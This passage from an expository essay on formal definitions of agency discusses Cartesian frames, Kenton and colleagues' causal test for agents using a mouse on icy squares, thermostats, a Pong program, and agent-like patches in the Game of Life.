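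However, we can't tell from a frame whether it contains an agent. If we exchange the rows and columns of the first table, the weather becomes an agent that controls the rain, and the umbrella becomes part of its environment. The two frames are equally valid mathematically, just as either player can be the agent in Abel's game of poker. The frames also keep a form of dualism, which is why Garrabrant and colleagues call them Cartesian. The agent in each frame is formally separate from its environment and can freely choose any row. In the Game of Life, the grid has only one actual initial state, so only one entry of the table describes what happened. The others describe what would have happened if the square or its surroundings had been different.

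### A mouse on ice

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, use such alternatives to test for agency. They define an agent as a system that would switch to a different policy if its actions had different effects. Their "policy" is the rule a system follows once it has adjusted to its situation, whereas in the history-based formalism learning doesn't change the policy.

In their example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and goes left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and slips to the opposite side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it tries to go left, the probability is 0.3.

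An experimenter can change the cheese's usual location or how slippery the ice is, and give the mouse enough trials to notice. If the cheese is now on the left with probability 0.9, the mouse should learn to go left. If the cheese stays mostly on the right but the mouse now slips three times out of four, it should also learn to go left, because trying to go left usually takes it to the right.

In a further experiment, the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. The mouse then has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, so its position was only a means to its goal, the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn such comparisons into a procedure that identifies which variables are decisions, which are goals, and which decisions and goals belong to the same agent.

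The test excludes systems that produce a good result by accident. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. A thermostat by itself also fails the test. If somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat keeps switching it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Likewise, if somebody swaps the up and down controls of a trained Pong program that has stopped learning, the program will keep moving the wrong way. The training process passes the test, because it would have produced a different program if the controls had been swapped during training. In the standard formalism, by contrast, even a program that always moves up is an agent.

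Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right agents and goals, but only under strong assumptions. For example, every agent must respond optimally to every change, and experimenters must be able to set each cause-and-effect relationship however they like. Real animals and programs don't always respond optimally, so a real agent could fail the test by responding too slowly or not at all.

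The test could still distinguish patches of Life that have identical rings. We can't change the rule of the grid in one place, but we could put machinery outside a patch to reverse the effect of its outputs on the survival of its heart. A block would stay the same, but a patch that simulates a successful learner would eventually change its outputs. The learner would stop responding to such reversals if its outputs no longer affected the heart. But we would first have to choose which cells record the patch's choices and which record the outcome, and the rule of Life treats all cells alike.
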